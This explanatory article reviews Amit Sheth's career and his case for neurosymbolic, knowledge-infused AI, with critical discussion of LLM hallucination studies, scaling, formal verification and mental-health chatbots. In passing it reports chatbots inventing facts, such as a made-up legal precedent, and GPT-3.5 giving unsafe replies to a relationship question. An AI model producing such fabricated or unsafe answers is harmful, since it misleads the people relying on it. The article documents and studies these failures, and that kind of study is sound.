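# Amit Sheth on large language models, scaling and trustworthy AI

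## Sheth's career and his view of AI before ChatGPT

Amit Sheth is a computer scientist at the University of South Carolina, where he founded the AI Institute in 2019. He is also the founding director of the Indian AI Research Organisation (IAIRO). His field is data semantics, the attempt to record what data mean in a form software can use. Since well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he has argued that AI systems that learn only from data will stay unreliable and hard to explain, and that developers should build explicit human knowledge into them. The argument came out of some thirty years of work on databases, web search and medical records.

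### From databases to semantic search

Sheth earned an engineering degree at BITS Pilani in India in 1981 and a doctorate at Ohio State University in 1985, then went into industrial research. From 1989 to 1994 he worked at Bellcore, the research company of the American regional telephone companies. Large firms like these run many databases, designed by different teams at different times. One database may list a person as a "customer" and another as a "subscriber", and a program cannot tell that the two words mean the same thing. *Commercialization*, a page on Sheth's website, describes two systems he built to address this problem. BERDI was a graphical tool for joining the designs of Bellcore's large old applications. InfoHarness, begun in 1993, attached descriptive labels (metadata) to documents and source code in different formats, so that people could search them together through a browser.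 His biggest commercial disappointment, he writes, was failing to persuade Bellcore's managers to aim at web search.

He left for the University of Georgia in 1994 and became an early advocate of the semantic web, a programme to publish data online in a form whose meaning software could process. It gives each thing its own web address, records facts about it in a standard format (RDF), and uses a logical language (OWL) to define terms and what follows from them. In *Semantics for the Semantic Web*, Sheth, Ramakrishnan and Thomas (2005) warned that a semantic web based purely on description logics, the formal systems behind OWL, would fall short of its potential. They wanted to use the looser, implicit meaning in data as well.

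By then he had already tried the idea commercially. He founded the company Taalee in August 1999, according to *Entrepreneurship & Industry Employment*, a list of his posts on the AIISC website. A keyword search engine matches strings of letters, whereas Taalee's engine tried to identify the person or organisation a string named, then used stored facts about that entity to find and present related material. The store, called WorldModel, held hundreds of millions of entries across about 25 subject areas, according to *Knowledge Graphs and Knowledge Networks* (Sheth, Padhee and Gyrard, 2020). Taalee merged into Voquette in 2001 and then into Semagix in 2002. By Sheth's account, most of the world's thirty largest financial institutions went on to use Semagix software to check their customers' identities.

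Google added a knowledge graph to its search engine in 2012, which Sheth sees as a vindication. In a 2023 interview, IEEE Computer Society's *Educator, Researcher, and Entrepreneur Extraordinaire*, he predicted that systems combining learned models with explicit knowledge would beat generative AI, just as knowledge-enhanced search had beaten search by machine learning alone. The precedent probably supports less than he takes from it. It suggests that explicit facts were worth adding to the search engines of 2012, but leaves open whether a model that has learned from vastly more text still needs them.

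In 2007 Sheth moved to Wright State University in Dayton, Ohio, where he founded and directed Kno.e.sis, a centre for what he called knowledge-enabled computing. Kno.e.sis' *Director*, a university profile, puts the centre's size at about 100 researchers from computer science, biomedicine and cognitive science. Work there contributed to two more companies, ezDI, which processes clinical text, and Cognovi Labs, which detects emotion in social media posts. Sheth has founded or co-founded at least four companies, most of them built on knowledge-based technology, so he has had a commercial as well as a scholarly interest in the approach he recommends.

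South Carolina recruited him in 2019 to start a university-wide institute. Sexton (2020), in *Intelligence, all over campus*, reported that deans from ten colleges met him when he visited before taking over, and that the university had committed $1 million a year for five years. The institute had nearly 50 researchers under his directorship, which ended in September 2023, according to AIISC's *Dr. Amit Sheth*. A few months into the job, he appeared on a university podcast episode titled "Should We Be Worried About Artificial Intelligence?". According to the host's summary, *Amit Sheth* (Danaher, 2019), he explained the institute's motto of turning "big data into smart data", told listeners that they need to be careful and concerned about emerging AI technologies, and discussed ethical problems he had met in his own research.

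### Language models, knowledge graphs and neurosymbolic AI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely next time. Developers don't enter facts into the model; it learns about the world because that information helps it predict text.

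A knowledge graph stores facts as named relationships between things, in a form that both people and machines can read. The term dates back to 1972, according to *Towards a format for describing networks* (2025). In *Knowledge will Propel Machine Understanding of Content*, Sheth, Perera and colleagues (2017) give the example of a tweet that complains about "the new space movie with Sandra Bullock" without naming the film. A graph with only a few rows could identify the film.

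| Thing | Relationship | Thing |
|---|---|---|
| Sandra Bullock | starred in | *Gravity* |
| *Gravity* | is a | space film |
| *The Martian* | is a | space film |

A program searches for a space film linked to Bullock and finds only *Gravity*. It can print the two rows it used as its explanation, and an editor can correct a wrong row. In practice, "space movie" on its own meant *Gravity* in the autumn of 2013 and *The Martian* two years later, so Sheth's group built a system that combined facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, with time-sensitive associations collected from Twitter.

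An LLM can reach the same answer differently. Its training text included many sentences in which Bullock, space and *Gravity* occur together. The association is somewhere in its weights, mixed with everything else, so there is no single row that anyone can inspect.

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic systems. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) describe neural networks as good at perception (recognizing patterns in raw data) and explicit symbols and graphs as suited to cognition (reasoning and planning with background knowledge). The field predates Sheth's work. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Saker, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trace its roots to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which is older than AI as a field, and date regular use of the name to the 1990s. Sheth's own contribution is called knowledge-infused learning, a group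 of methods that put external knowledge into a neural network at depths he calls shallow, semi-deep and deep. He says his group began that work in 2016.

### "Data alone is not enough"

Sheth's central claim predates ChatGPT by six years. The first version of *Knowledge will Propel Machine Understanding of Content* appeared in October 2016. In it, Sheth and his co-authors challenged a slogan from Google researchers, "the unreasonable effectiveness of data", which they took to mean that data alone is sufficient. They argued that knowledge is indispensable in three situations: where labelled examples are scarce, where the thing to recognise is complex or only implied, and where an application has to combine different kinds of data, such as sensor readings and text.

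Implied meaning was their strongest example. In their samples, 21% of references to films in tweets and 40% of references to books didn't include the title. A doctor's note that a patient "showed accumulation of fluid in his extremities" describes oedema without using the word, as did about 35% of mentions of oedema in the clinical notes they studied. Sheth and colleagues added that they had seen no method, data-driven or otherwise, that could decode such references without background knowledge. This may well have been true in 2017. It no longer holds if background knowledge has to mean a separate knowledge base, since a present-day chatbot will usually name the Bullock film without one.

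Another of their examples has held up better. Kno.e.sis built a search tool for online drug forums that combined a formal vocabulary of drugs with slang dictionaries and rules about doses, so that a search for buprenorphine also found posts about "bupe" and "subbies". The research revealed unexpected abuse of an over-the-counter medicine, and the US Food and Drug Administration later issued a warning. Explicit knowledge led to this discovery, though nobody tested whether a purely statistical tool could have made it too.

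By 2020 Sheth was addressing language models directly. In *Semantics of the Black-Box*, Gaur, Faldu and Sheth (2020) discussed BERT, RoBERTa and T5, then the leading models, and argued that training a model to predict words in general text is not designed to teach it the specialist knowledge of any field. They gave one such model a post by a person who complained that others "insisted that what I have is depression", even though manic episodes are not characteristic of depression. Asked whether the writer suffered from depression, the model wrongly answered yes. One wrong answer proves little about how often a model fails. They were more troubled that nobody could find out why it had failed, since a display of the words the network had attended to is of some use to an engineer but hardly any to a clinician.

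Sheth also acknowledged problems with knowledge graphs, the approach he favoured. He, Padhee and Gyrard conceded that errors and gaps spread quickly in these graphs, whether people or programs compile them, and that facts such as the name of the American president go out of date. They noted that some companies employ thousands of people to maintain their graphs, which they took as a sign of how much companies value them, though the figure could also indicate how much the graphs cost.

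### Three waves of AI

Before ChatGPT, Sheth set out his position most fully in *The Duality of Data and Knowledge Across the Three Waves of AI* (2021), an essay he wrote with Krishnaprasad Thirunarayan of Wright State. The essay takes its framework from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had divided the history of AI into a wave of handcrafted rules, a wave of statistical learning and a wave still to come.

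In the first wave of AI, people wrote knowledge down as rules and programs applied them. DARPA gave tax software as an example in its testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2019). These systems could reason forward from causes to effects and backward from symptoms to a likely disease, and the more flexible ones could withdraw a conclusion when a new fact contradicted it. Anyone could audit the steps. But writing rules by hand takes a lot of labour, and it hardly works for perception. It is close to impossible to write rules that describe, pixel by pixel, what a dog looks like.

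Second-wave systems find those features themselves. Sheth and Thirunarayan accept that deep learning had overtaken people on some tasks, but they object that the networks may learn the wrong things. A classifier that separates photographs of wolves from photographs of dogs may really be separating snowy backgrounds from ordinary ones, and it will pass every test in which the wolves stand in snow. The training data may also lack what matters most. For rare events, such as an uncommon disease, they would add what specialists already know. Other events have not happened yet, such as a new way for a driverless car to fail, so an engineer has to describe or simulate them. Data may also be skewed because they come only from social media, for example, or from one part of the population. A formal description of the skew would let a system assess whether a conclusion is warranted.

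For the third wave they propose a two-stage design. A neural network recognises objects and relationships in the raw input and writes them into a knowledge graph. A symbolic program then reasons over the graph and reaches a decision that a person can follow. They illustrate this with the shape puzzles in intelligence tests. The network recognises that a circle lies inside a square, and a separate program with rules for geometric analogy works out which figure comes next.

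The "duality" of the title means that data and knowledge can each be used to improve the other. The 2017 paper gives a medical example. Large medical knowledge bases had many classifications (this disease is a kind of that one) but few other links, such as those between diseases and symptoms. Sheth's group ran algorithms over patient records to propose missing links, and a medical expert checked them. A medical knowledge base can also be used to find inconsistencies in a patient's record.

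Sheth and Thirunarayan also ask why anyone would make a machine rediscover from data what people have spent decades writing down and verifying. This is a fair question about efficiency, but the answer depends on how much work it takes to put the written knowledge into usable form. They assert that people can now create and maintain such knowledge at scale, but give no figures. The essay also reports no experiment comparing a hybrid system with a purely neural one. Their account of the third wave is partly their own interpretation, since DARPA (2018) announced that it wanted "contextual reasoning" from the next generation of systems, and Sheth and Thirunarayan equated that goal with neurosymbolic AI.

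They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, only a few lines. They described some of its output as a "locally sensible but globally incoherent collage of sentence fragments". They also worried that machine-written text would spread across the web, enter later training data and reinforce existing biases. They concluded that the success of deep learning had created a "false sense that data alone is enough".

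That phrase covers two claims that need different evidence. The first, about ability, is that a model without explicit knowledge will keep producing incoherent text and missing what an expert would see. A better model could refute this by doing the task. The second, about assurance, is that in medicine or driving somebody has to be able to check why a system made a decision and guarantee what it will not do. A high test score does not provide that, however large the model.

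## Does making language models larger cure hallucination?

A model hallucinates when it produces fluent text that is false or unsupported by facts or sources. One proposed cure is scaling, which means giving a model more adjustable weights, training text and computing power. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Sheth rejected this cure in a keynote to a workshop at AAAI, a major academic AI conference.

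### Plausible words and the world they describe

Sheth (2023), in *From NLP to NLU*, distinguished two kinds of meaning. Distributional semantics covers which words plausibly go together, and a language model learns it by predicting text. World model semantics covers the things words describe and how those things relate to and affect each other. Sheth asked whether a model that learns enough about words will also acquire a model of the world, and answered no, "not directly, not specifically, not adequately". He thus left open that a model could get some knowledge of the world from word statistics, but denied that this knowledge would be adequate.

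One of Sheth's examples concerned recent events. A language model can assign a probability to a whole sentence, and a program could treat any sentence below some threshold as false. "Obama just won the 2032 Election" gets a tiny probability, so the program labels it false. Presumably Sheth's worry was that it would also label a report of a real election false if the election took place after the model's training text ended. The probability measures how well a sentence fits older text, so surprising news gets a low probability even when it is true.

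Another example was the question "What was the colour of Napoleon's white horse?", which contains its own answer. Sheth reasoned that people hardly ever ask for something they have just stated, so the question is improbable, and a system that works by plausibility will handle it badly. He added that such a system doesn't understand what it reads.

This explanation seems to confuse the probability of a question with the probability of an answer given that question. A chatbot takes the question as given and predicts what follows, so it doesn't need to estimate how likely anyone was to ask it. After a sentence containing "white horse", "white" may well be the most likely colour, even if the sentence is odd. Odd questions can still cause trouble because the training text contains few like them, but more data might fix that.

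Sheth's riddle about Mike is harder to dismiss. Mike's mother had four children, and three of them are Luis, Drake and Matilda. What is the fourth one called? He asked ten people, who first answered "Mike" or said it sounded like a trick. To answer "Mike", a listener has to assume, without being told, that Mike is a child and not a pet, that siblings don't share a name, and that not every word can be a child's name. Sheth argued that a model has no reason to make these assumptions, since probabilities over words don't supply common sense. But text reflects such assumptions (siblings in stories nearly always have different names), so whether a model learns them has to be tested. Sheth reported the people's answers but not how often any model failed.

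Hallucination also follows from Sheth's account of how language models work. A model asked to complete a sentence about the director of Sheth's institute assigns some probability to "Amit Sheth" and less to every other word in its vocabulary. The same process can therefore produce a wrong name that reads just as well as the right one. If Sheth is right, hallucination comes from the ordinary working of the model, so engineers can't find and remove it like a defect. He listed it with recency, common sense and insufficient data as problems to solve before a system could understand language, explain itself to its users and operate safely.

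### Forty labellers

Sheth expected his opponents to reply that they would make the models larger and train them to follow instructions. The leading example of such training was InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Contractors wrote sample answers to prompts and ranked several answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second network to predict the rankings, then adjusted the language model to produce answers that this network scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

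OpenAI used about 40 labellers, which seemed to Sheth too few to cover the breadth of knowledge in a large model's training data. He also complained that the method compresses the richness of human knowledge into a mere label.

The labellers' job was to show the model which kinds of answer people prefer, and 40 people can do a fair amount of that. Most of the facts were already in the model's training text, so the complaint about the number of labellers partly misses the purpose of the method. It has more force for specialist questions, where a labeller who can't tell a true answer from a plausible one may reward the plausible one. A ranking does record that one answer beat another without recording why, but the contractors' sample answers contained much more information than a label. Sheth's remedy was to bring in knowledge graphs.

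### The Hallucination Vulnerability Index

Later that year Sheth co-wrote a study that tried to measure the problem. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) opens with two chatbot errors. In an advertisement, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which a European telescope had taken in 2004. The team put the resulting fall in Google's market value at $140 billion. In the other case, a lawyer suing an airline filed a document citing a precedent that ChatGPT had made up. The paper also cites the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly for fear of machine-made propaganda. That is a rather different danger, because propagandists produce false text deliberately.

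The study calls a hallucination a "factual mirage" if it follows a true prompt and a "silver lining" if it follows a false one. Either can be intrinsic (roughly, a minor distortion) or extrinsic (a substantial invention). One model, given a prompt saying that Kamala Harris and Elon Musk were getting married, described the ceremony, the 50 guests and a saxophone solo by Harris's ex-husband. Rawte and colleagues class this as an extrinsic silver lining. They also grade hallucinations as mild, moderate or alarming, and divide them into six types.

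| Type | Example | Sentences in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual voice (invented quotation) | Pfizer's chief executive calls a vaccine "a giant leap for humanity" | 42,544 |
| Generated golem (invented person) | A rescuer named Hasan Cetin at an earthquake in Turkey | 18,971 |
| Geographic erratum (wrong place) | The Pentagon is in India | 18,812 |
| Numeric nuisance (wrong figure) | Twitter lays off 600 people instead of 200 | 16,245 |
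| Time wrap (mixed-up periods) | Barack Obama is president during the war in Ukraine | 12,170 |
| Acronym ambiguity (wrong expansion) | The R in RLHF stands for "reward-free" | 4,310 |

To build the dataset, the team gave 15 models 5,000 prompts each. Half were tweets from the *New York Times*, which they treated as true, and half were false claims collected by the fact-checking site Politifact. Crowd workers labelled the resulting 75,000 passages sentence by sentence, with four labels per sentence, and a statistical tool combined their judgments. The published total of about 129,000 annotated sentences seems to be a mistake, because the figures for intrinsic silver linings add up to exactly half the total printed for that category. Correcting this brings the overall total to about 113,000.

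Some of the labels are also debatable. Obama really was president when Russia first sent forces into Ukraine in 2014. A model that is given a false headline and writes a matching story may be doing what the user appears to want, which is a fault when the user needs news but not when they are writing fiction.

From these labels the team computed a Hallucination Vulnerability Index (HVI) for each model. In simpler letters, and without a summation sign that is redundant if N is already a total, the formula is:

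HVI = 100/(2U) × [(N − M)(1 − m + δ₁) + (N − S)(1 − s + δ₂)]

Here U is the number of sentences a model wrote, and N is the number that contain a hallucination. M and S are the numbers of extrinsic factual mirages and extrinsic silver linings, and m and s are their rates. The corrections δ₁ and δ₂ start at zero. The team calculated a provisional score for every model, used the mean, the standard deviation and each model's rank to set the corrections, then recalculated the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100.

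As printed, the formula can rank a model with milder errors as more vulnerable. Suppose two models each write 100 sentences and hallucinate in 40. If one commits 20 extrinsic mirages and 20 extrinsic silver linings, its provisional score is 16. If the other commits only intrinsic hallucinations, which Rawte and colleagues call relatively minor, its score is 40. Either the formula contains a misprint or, despite its name, the index doesn't measure vulnerability.

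The study contradicts itself on whether larger models hallucinate more. An early passage says that susceptibility to hallucination rises as models grow, but the section devoted to the question concludes that there is no direct correlation, and that the quality of the training data, a lack of explicit training on facts and the model's overconfidence also matter. Results also varied by type of hallucination. With false prompts, larger models made fewer mistakes with numbers and acronyms, but they more often mixed up time periods and gave wrong places, and invented quotations rose markedly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Small models such as T5 rarely invented people or quotations, possibly because they wrote less elaborate text.

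Models trained without human feedback tended to hallucinate more, though the team said they hadn't evaluated this extensively. The finding is still awkward for Sheth, who had dismissed human-feedback training a few months earlier.

The scores cover 15 older models, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to the first GPT-4. The team scaled the index within that group, so the scores don't apply to newer models.

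The study also tried two remedies, neither of which used a knowledge graph. One replaced the words where one model's uncertainty was highest with another model's predictions. This removed some errors by removing content. For example, a sentence about Obama and Ukraine became a statement that "the country would not deploy troops to unknown". The other compared each sentence with Google search results and flagged about 26% of sentences for a person to review.

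Sheth and three co-authors taught a tutorial, *Hallucination in Large Foundation Models*, in May 2026 (Rawte, Chadha and colleagues, 2026). In the abstract, they still call hallucination "a critical challenge". They keep the categories from 2023 and add computer code and models that handle images, where false text can accompany a misleading picture or video. They do not claim in the abstract that larger models hallucinate more.

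### The case that scale, training and tools have worked

Defenders of scaling can accept nearly everything Sheth said about how models learn and still reject his conclusion. A model predicts the last line of a long calculation best if it can calculate. As a network grows and trains on more text, it can keep reducing its errors only by capturing more of what produced the text, and much of that is the world the text describes. Developers then train models on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct answers over plausible ones. They also connect models to search engines, so a model can check an election result against today's news instead of relying on how well it fits old text.

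A 2026 achievement supports the view that language models learn more than which words go together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so Claude was translating and filling gaps more than discovering. But it is hard to see how a system that knew only which words go together could keep 13 million lines of formal argument consistent.

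Easy questions are arguably a fairer test of Sheth's claims, since his own examples were easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can answer, covering counting, arithmetic, common sense, following instructions and reading pictures. The Google researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Each starting question has three variants with, for example, different wording or objects. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

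When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and variants, the average for those five models fell to 86%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 92.4%. All five models reached 100% when one success in four was enough, so they were able to succeed but didn't do so consistently.

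Some of the fall is probably arithmetic. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. This is still a problem for anyone who gives a model a task with many steps, because the chance of error compounds in the same way.

The exam tests reliability in general, not just whether a model invents facts. Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on text. The results are therefore more encouraging than the headline figure for a written riddle like the one about Mike, but they can't be used to estimate an everyday error rate because of how the questions were selected.

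In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) asked models to combine unrelated subjects, such as the periodic table and tarot cards, as if they belonged together. The prompts reliably produced hallucinations across a range of models, though models built for step-by-step reasoning varied in how susceptible they were. Sato attributes the danger to fusing concepts without grounding, which is close to Sheth's diagnosis. However, the prompts were designed to cause hallucinations, and the models are now well over a year old.

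None of this isolates the effect of size. Models from late 2026 differ from those of early 2023 in training and tools as well as scale, and any of these could have caused the improvement. *SO-Arena* (2026), which compares 18 models, offers more direct evidence. Its two most reliable models ranked only sixth and eighth in performance. On one component of reliability, the larger model scored higher in every family released in two sizes, but some models with 4 billion weights beat others with 9 or 27 billion. Size seems to help when other things are equal, but models rarely differ only in size.

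So Sheth was probably right that size alone would not cure hallucination. His prediction that human feedback would add little looks much weaker.

### Understanding and reliability

In the keynote, Sheth claims that LLMs can't understand and that they aren't reliable enough. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence from tests bears mostly on reliability. Sheth still has a case on reliability, because a model that fails one in seven families of easy questions isn't fit to work unchecked where a mistake could kill someone. How much reliability is enough depends on the job and on how often people fail at it.

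Sheth's claim that LLMs lack understanding is harder to defend. He inferred it from questions that he expected models to get wrong. By the same reasoning, right answers to new questions should count as evidence of understanding. He could reply that a system understands only if it contains an explicit model of concepts and their relationships. But then LLMs would lack understanding by definition, so no test result could count for or against the claim, and it would no longer be a reason to expect errors.

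### When a proof checker inspects the work

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from stated definitions and axioms. If an LLM writes a proof and the checker accepts it, nobody has to trust the LLM's reasoning. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies this method to ordinary software. Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

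A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), explains the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's team automatically converted these tests into formal statements that no input up to 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Claude then had to prove the statements about the machine code itself, and a checker called Rocq verified the proofs, which ran to about 180 million lines.

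Sheth could fairly claim this as a success for neurosymbolic AI. A neural network proposes candidates and an explicit system of rules decides which to accept, so the guarantee comes entirely from the rules.

Sheth and Thirunarayan, however, had wanted the symbolic program to do the reasoning. Here the network does the difficult reasoning and the symbolic program checks it. The checker contains rules of logic but no expert knowledge about software, and no one built a knowledge graph to help Claude find the proofs. The case therefore supports Sheth's view of assurance but is evidence against his view of what networks can do.

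He might also point to a gap that checkers leave. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that a checker can't verify that the formal statement describes the real program or expresses what anyone wanted. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but their examples are good. Researchers gave one system a deliberately false step, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system translated x as a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false statement became provable. In another study, 89.5% of an LLM agent's graduate-level statements passed the checker's first test, which was whether they were well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

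Hallucination can thus move from the proof into the statement being proved. Anthropic's project avoided much of this by taking its statements from existing tests and reasoning about the compiled code. Tolmach and Klaus, by contrast, were mainly worried about models that write the description, the specification and the proof when nobody reviews the first two. Even so, the method needs a question that someone can state formally. The most common error in the 2023 dataset was the invented quotation, and a system needs a source to check what Pfizer's chief executive said, because no theorem can establish it.

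## Does health care AI need explicit medical knowledge?

Sheth has applied his argument to medicine more fully than to any other field. In a March 2023 profile for the University of South Carolina, Danaher wrote that doctors and nurses often see AI predictions as untrustworthy and unusable, because nobody explains how the algorithm works and it doesn't follow the practice guidelines clinicians must follow. The profile cites no survey to support this claim about clinicians' attitudes. Sheth's remedy was to tie neural networks to "the knowledge that humans understand and create and manage".

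The complaint concerns assurance more than ability, so it would survive a cure for hallucination.

### Where the knowledge enters the network

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. In 2019, Sheth and three colleagues set out three degrees of knowledge infusion, which differ in how far into those layers the outside knowledge reaches.

Shallow infusion adjusts the numbers fed into the network, or attaches a small extra module and leaves the main network unchanged. Semi-deep infusion changes something inside the network, such as the attention mechanism, which sets how strongly each word affects the interpretation of every other word. If a medical graph links "intrusive thoughts" to obsessive-compulsive disorder, the network can then give that phrase more weight. Deep infusion would supply knowledge at several layers, with more abstract concepts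 going to the layers that handle more abstract patterns.

In his 2023 keynote, Sheth gave examples and rated each degree as a remedy for hallucination.

| Degree | Where the knowledge enters | Examples | Sheth's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | Ordinary language models | Unsatisfactory |
| Shallow | The input or an added module | SEDO, K-Adapter | Gets by without really solving the problem |
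| Semi-deep | The network's internal layers | KALA, TDLR | Better, but not a full solution |
| Deep | Several layers, matched by level of abstraction | None labelled as such | Broadly solves the problem |

These ratings are Sheth's own judgements, not measurements. He labelled no example of the only degree that he expected to solve the problem broadly.

Infusion doesn't automatically produce explanations either. Sheth and colleagues concede in their 2023 article on neurosymbolic AI that converting a graph into numbers loses some of the graph's meaning, especially the relationships, and that the result explains little to an end user. Sheth therefore suggested in the keynote that developers can bring the knowledge down to the level of the data for classification or recommendation. But he thought a system that makes decisions and explains them most likely has to bring the data up to the level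 of the knowledge, by matching what a patient wrote to concepts that a clinician uses.

### A chatbot that follows an anxiety questionnaire

His main tool for this is process knowledge, the steps that an expert follows. *Process Knowledge-Infused AI* (Sheth, Gaur and colleagues, 2022) contrasts it with a knowledge graph, which has structure but doesn't put steps in order. A graph can record that restlessness is a symptom of anxiety, but not which question a clinician should ask first.

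Their example is the GAD-7, a questionnaire clinicians use to measure the severity of anxiety. One item is about "feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge". The group added follow-up questions to each item and gave every question a tag and a rank. The questions cover whether the person has the feeling (1), how often (2), what may be causing it (3), which remedies they have tried (4) and what other symptoms they have (5).

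In the keynote's illustration, a user tells a chatbot that they have felt nervous on more than half of recent days. An unconstrained model generates a question about whether the user feels "irritated or self destructive", then one about whether something extreme might happen to them. The constrained model generates questions about irritability and trouble relaxing, which are both on the questionnaire.

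Roy, Rawte and colleagues (2023), in *ProKnow*, built such a system. For each possible next question, their program adds up four scores:

1. how probable the language model finds the question
2. how well its tag and rank fit the question before it
3. how closely it matches concepts in a mental health knowledge base
4. how well its wording fits a list of terms that clinicians would connect with the condition

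The chatbot asks the question with the highest total. Two senior and two resident psychiatrists prepared the training questions, and a paraphrasing program expanded them to 800,000 examples.

Roy and colleagues found that the method made questions 89% safer and cut ordering errors by 96%. A question was scored as less safe the less its words matched the approved list, and the program had been built to choose words from that list. "Did you check your dopamine?" scored badly because "dopamine" wasn't on the list. The list included "nothing to live for", so a question containing that phrase would have scored well. The ordering errors were tiny to begin with, at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team also reported a bad outcome 18% of the time, often because the program had ranked a question wrongly.

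The models were small even for 2023, and the study involved no patients. It also left out an obvious comparison with a web form that prints the GAD-7, which would never ask a question out of order or use an unapproved word. To be worth using, a neural network has to ask better follow-up questions than the form, and nobody measured whether the answers helped a clinician.

### What the 47% and 70% measured

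The keynote's most striking result is in a bar chart labelled "Agreement with Experts", which shows 70% for the group's method and 47% for LLMs. These figures don't measure agreement with psychiatrists about a person's suicide risk, though the audience could easily have thought they did, because the chart stands beside an example of suicide risk assessment.

The slide credits the 2022 article on process knowledge for its numbers, but the article doesn't contain them. Later in 2023, Sheth and colleagues presented the same numbers as "expert satisfaction" and named OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as an example of the models that scored 47%. They cited *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2022), which doesn't contain the 47% either. The experiment is in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (Roy,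 Zi and colleagues, 2023), published a few months after the keynote. The experts who had helped build that paper's dataset were asked how often they found an explanation beneficial. They said 70% of the time for the group's explanations and 47% for the baseline, which highlighted the words that an older language model had weighted most heavily.

To control for bias, Roy and colleagues told the experts that people had written the group's explanations and that language models had produced the others. This probably created a bias instead. If clinicians distrust machines, as Sheth believes, they would favour whichever explanation they thought a person had written. The paper also doesn't give the number of explanations the experts rated.

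The method itself is simple enough to check by hand. It uses the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which the group reduced to six conditions, from a wish to be dead (C₁) to an aborted or interrupted attempt (C₆). A language model converts a Reddit post x and each condition into lists of numbers, and the program measures their similarity S. It treats condition j as met when

S(x, Cⱼ) ≥ θⱼ

where θⱼ is a threshold learned from labelled posts. Fixed rules then turn the conditions into a label. The first condition alone gives "indication", the first two give "ideation", the first five "behaviour" and all six "attempt". A clinician sees which conditions the program considered met and which passages it matched to them. That is closer to clinical reasoning than a scatter of highlighted words, although the similarity score behind each yes or no still comes from a network that nobody can inspect.

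Anyone can also inspect the rules, which contain a flaw. The fourth condition is intent without a specific plan, and the fifth is intent with one. Read literally, they can't both describe the same state of mind, yet the labels "behaviour" and "attempt" require both. Someone who had made an impulsive attempt without a plan could therefore receive a lower label. A reader can find this mistake because the rules are explicit, but the mistake also shows that a system can cite a respected clinical scale and still apply it wrongly.

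Three experts reviewed machine-generated labels for 448 posts and corrected 235 of them. Those 235 posts became the new dataset, which was small. The most accurate system on it was text-davinci-003, the model that Sheth and colleagues had said was outperformed. Roy and colleagues had put the scale's questions to it one at a time and applied the rules to its answers. This supports Sheth's view that clinical guidelines are useful, but it suggests that a capable model can use them from a prompt, without special training. It is unclear how much the questions contributed, because the paper gives no result for the same model without them.

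The 2022 study provides better evidence that the scale improves accuracy, at least for weaker models. It tested six models on data from 448 Reddit users. Adding the scale raised the accuracy of all six, by amounts ranging from 4 percentage points (RoBERTa) to 17 (Longformer). Word2Vec, the oldest model (2013), rose from 75% to 84%, level with the best of the newer models. ERNIE, which its developers had trained partly on knowledge graphs, scored only 68% without the scale. Roy and colleagues cautioned that they hadn't ruled out other explanations for the gains, such as additional data.

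### Consistency, reliability, explainability and safety

*Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems* (Gaur and Sheth, 2023; published in *AI Magazine* in 2024) turned these ideas into a general framework called CREST, named after four properties that Gaur and Sheth consider necessary for trust: consistency, reliability, explainability and safety. A consistent model gives the same answer however a user phrases the question. For reliability, they propose combining several LLMs, much as one might ask more than one annotator. Explanations should use the clinician's concepts, and to be safe, the model should ground its answers in expert guidelines. During training, a separate evaluator with access to medical knowledge would reward the models for answers that fit that knowledge.

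They grant that LLMs can be medically useful, and mention a child whose tethered cord syndrome ChatGPT identified after almost three years of pain. But they worry that the models' answers are unstable. They gave GPT-3.5 a question from someone who feared being a bad boyfriend, with an instruction about honest communication, and rephrased the question 20 times. Six of the replies were unsafe. From this they calculated that 9 million people could receive harmful answers if 100 million used such a model and 30% asked similar questions, which is a large estimate to base on one question.

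In a larger experiment, Gaur and Sheth tested seven LLMs on 20,000 moral questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude followed instructions more closely than Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, but even they scored below 0.5 out of 1 when the researchers compared the rule in the instruction with the rule the model said it had learned. They measured safety by whether the replies had a positive tone, a test that would pass a warm reply recommending a dangerous dose and might fail a blunt warning.

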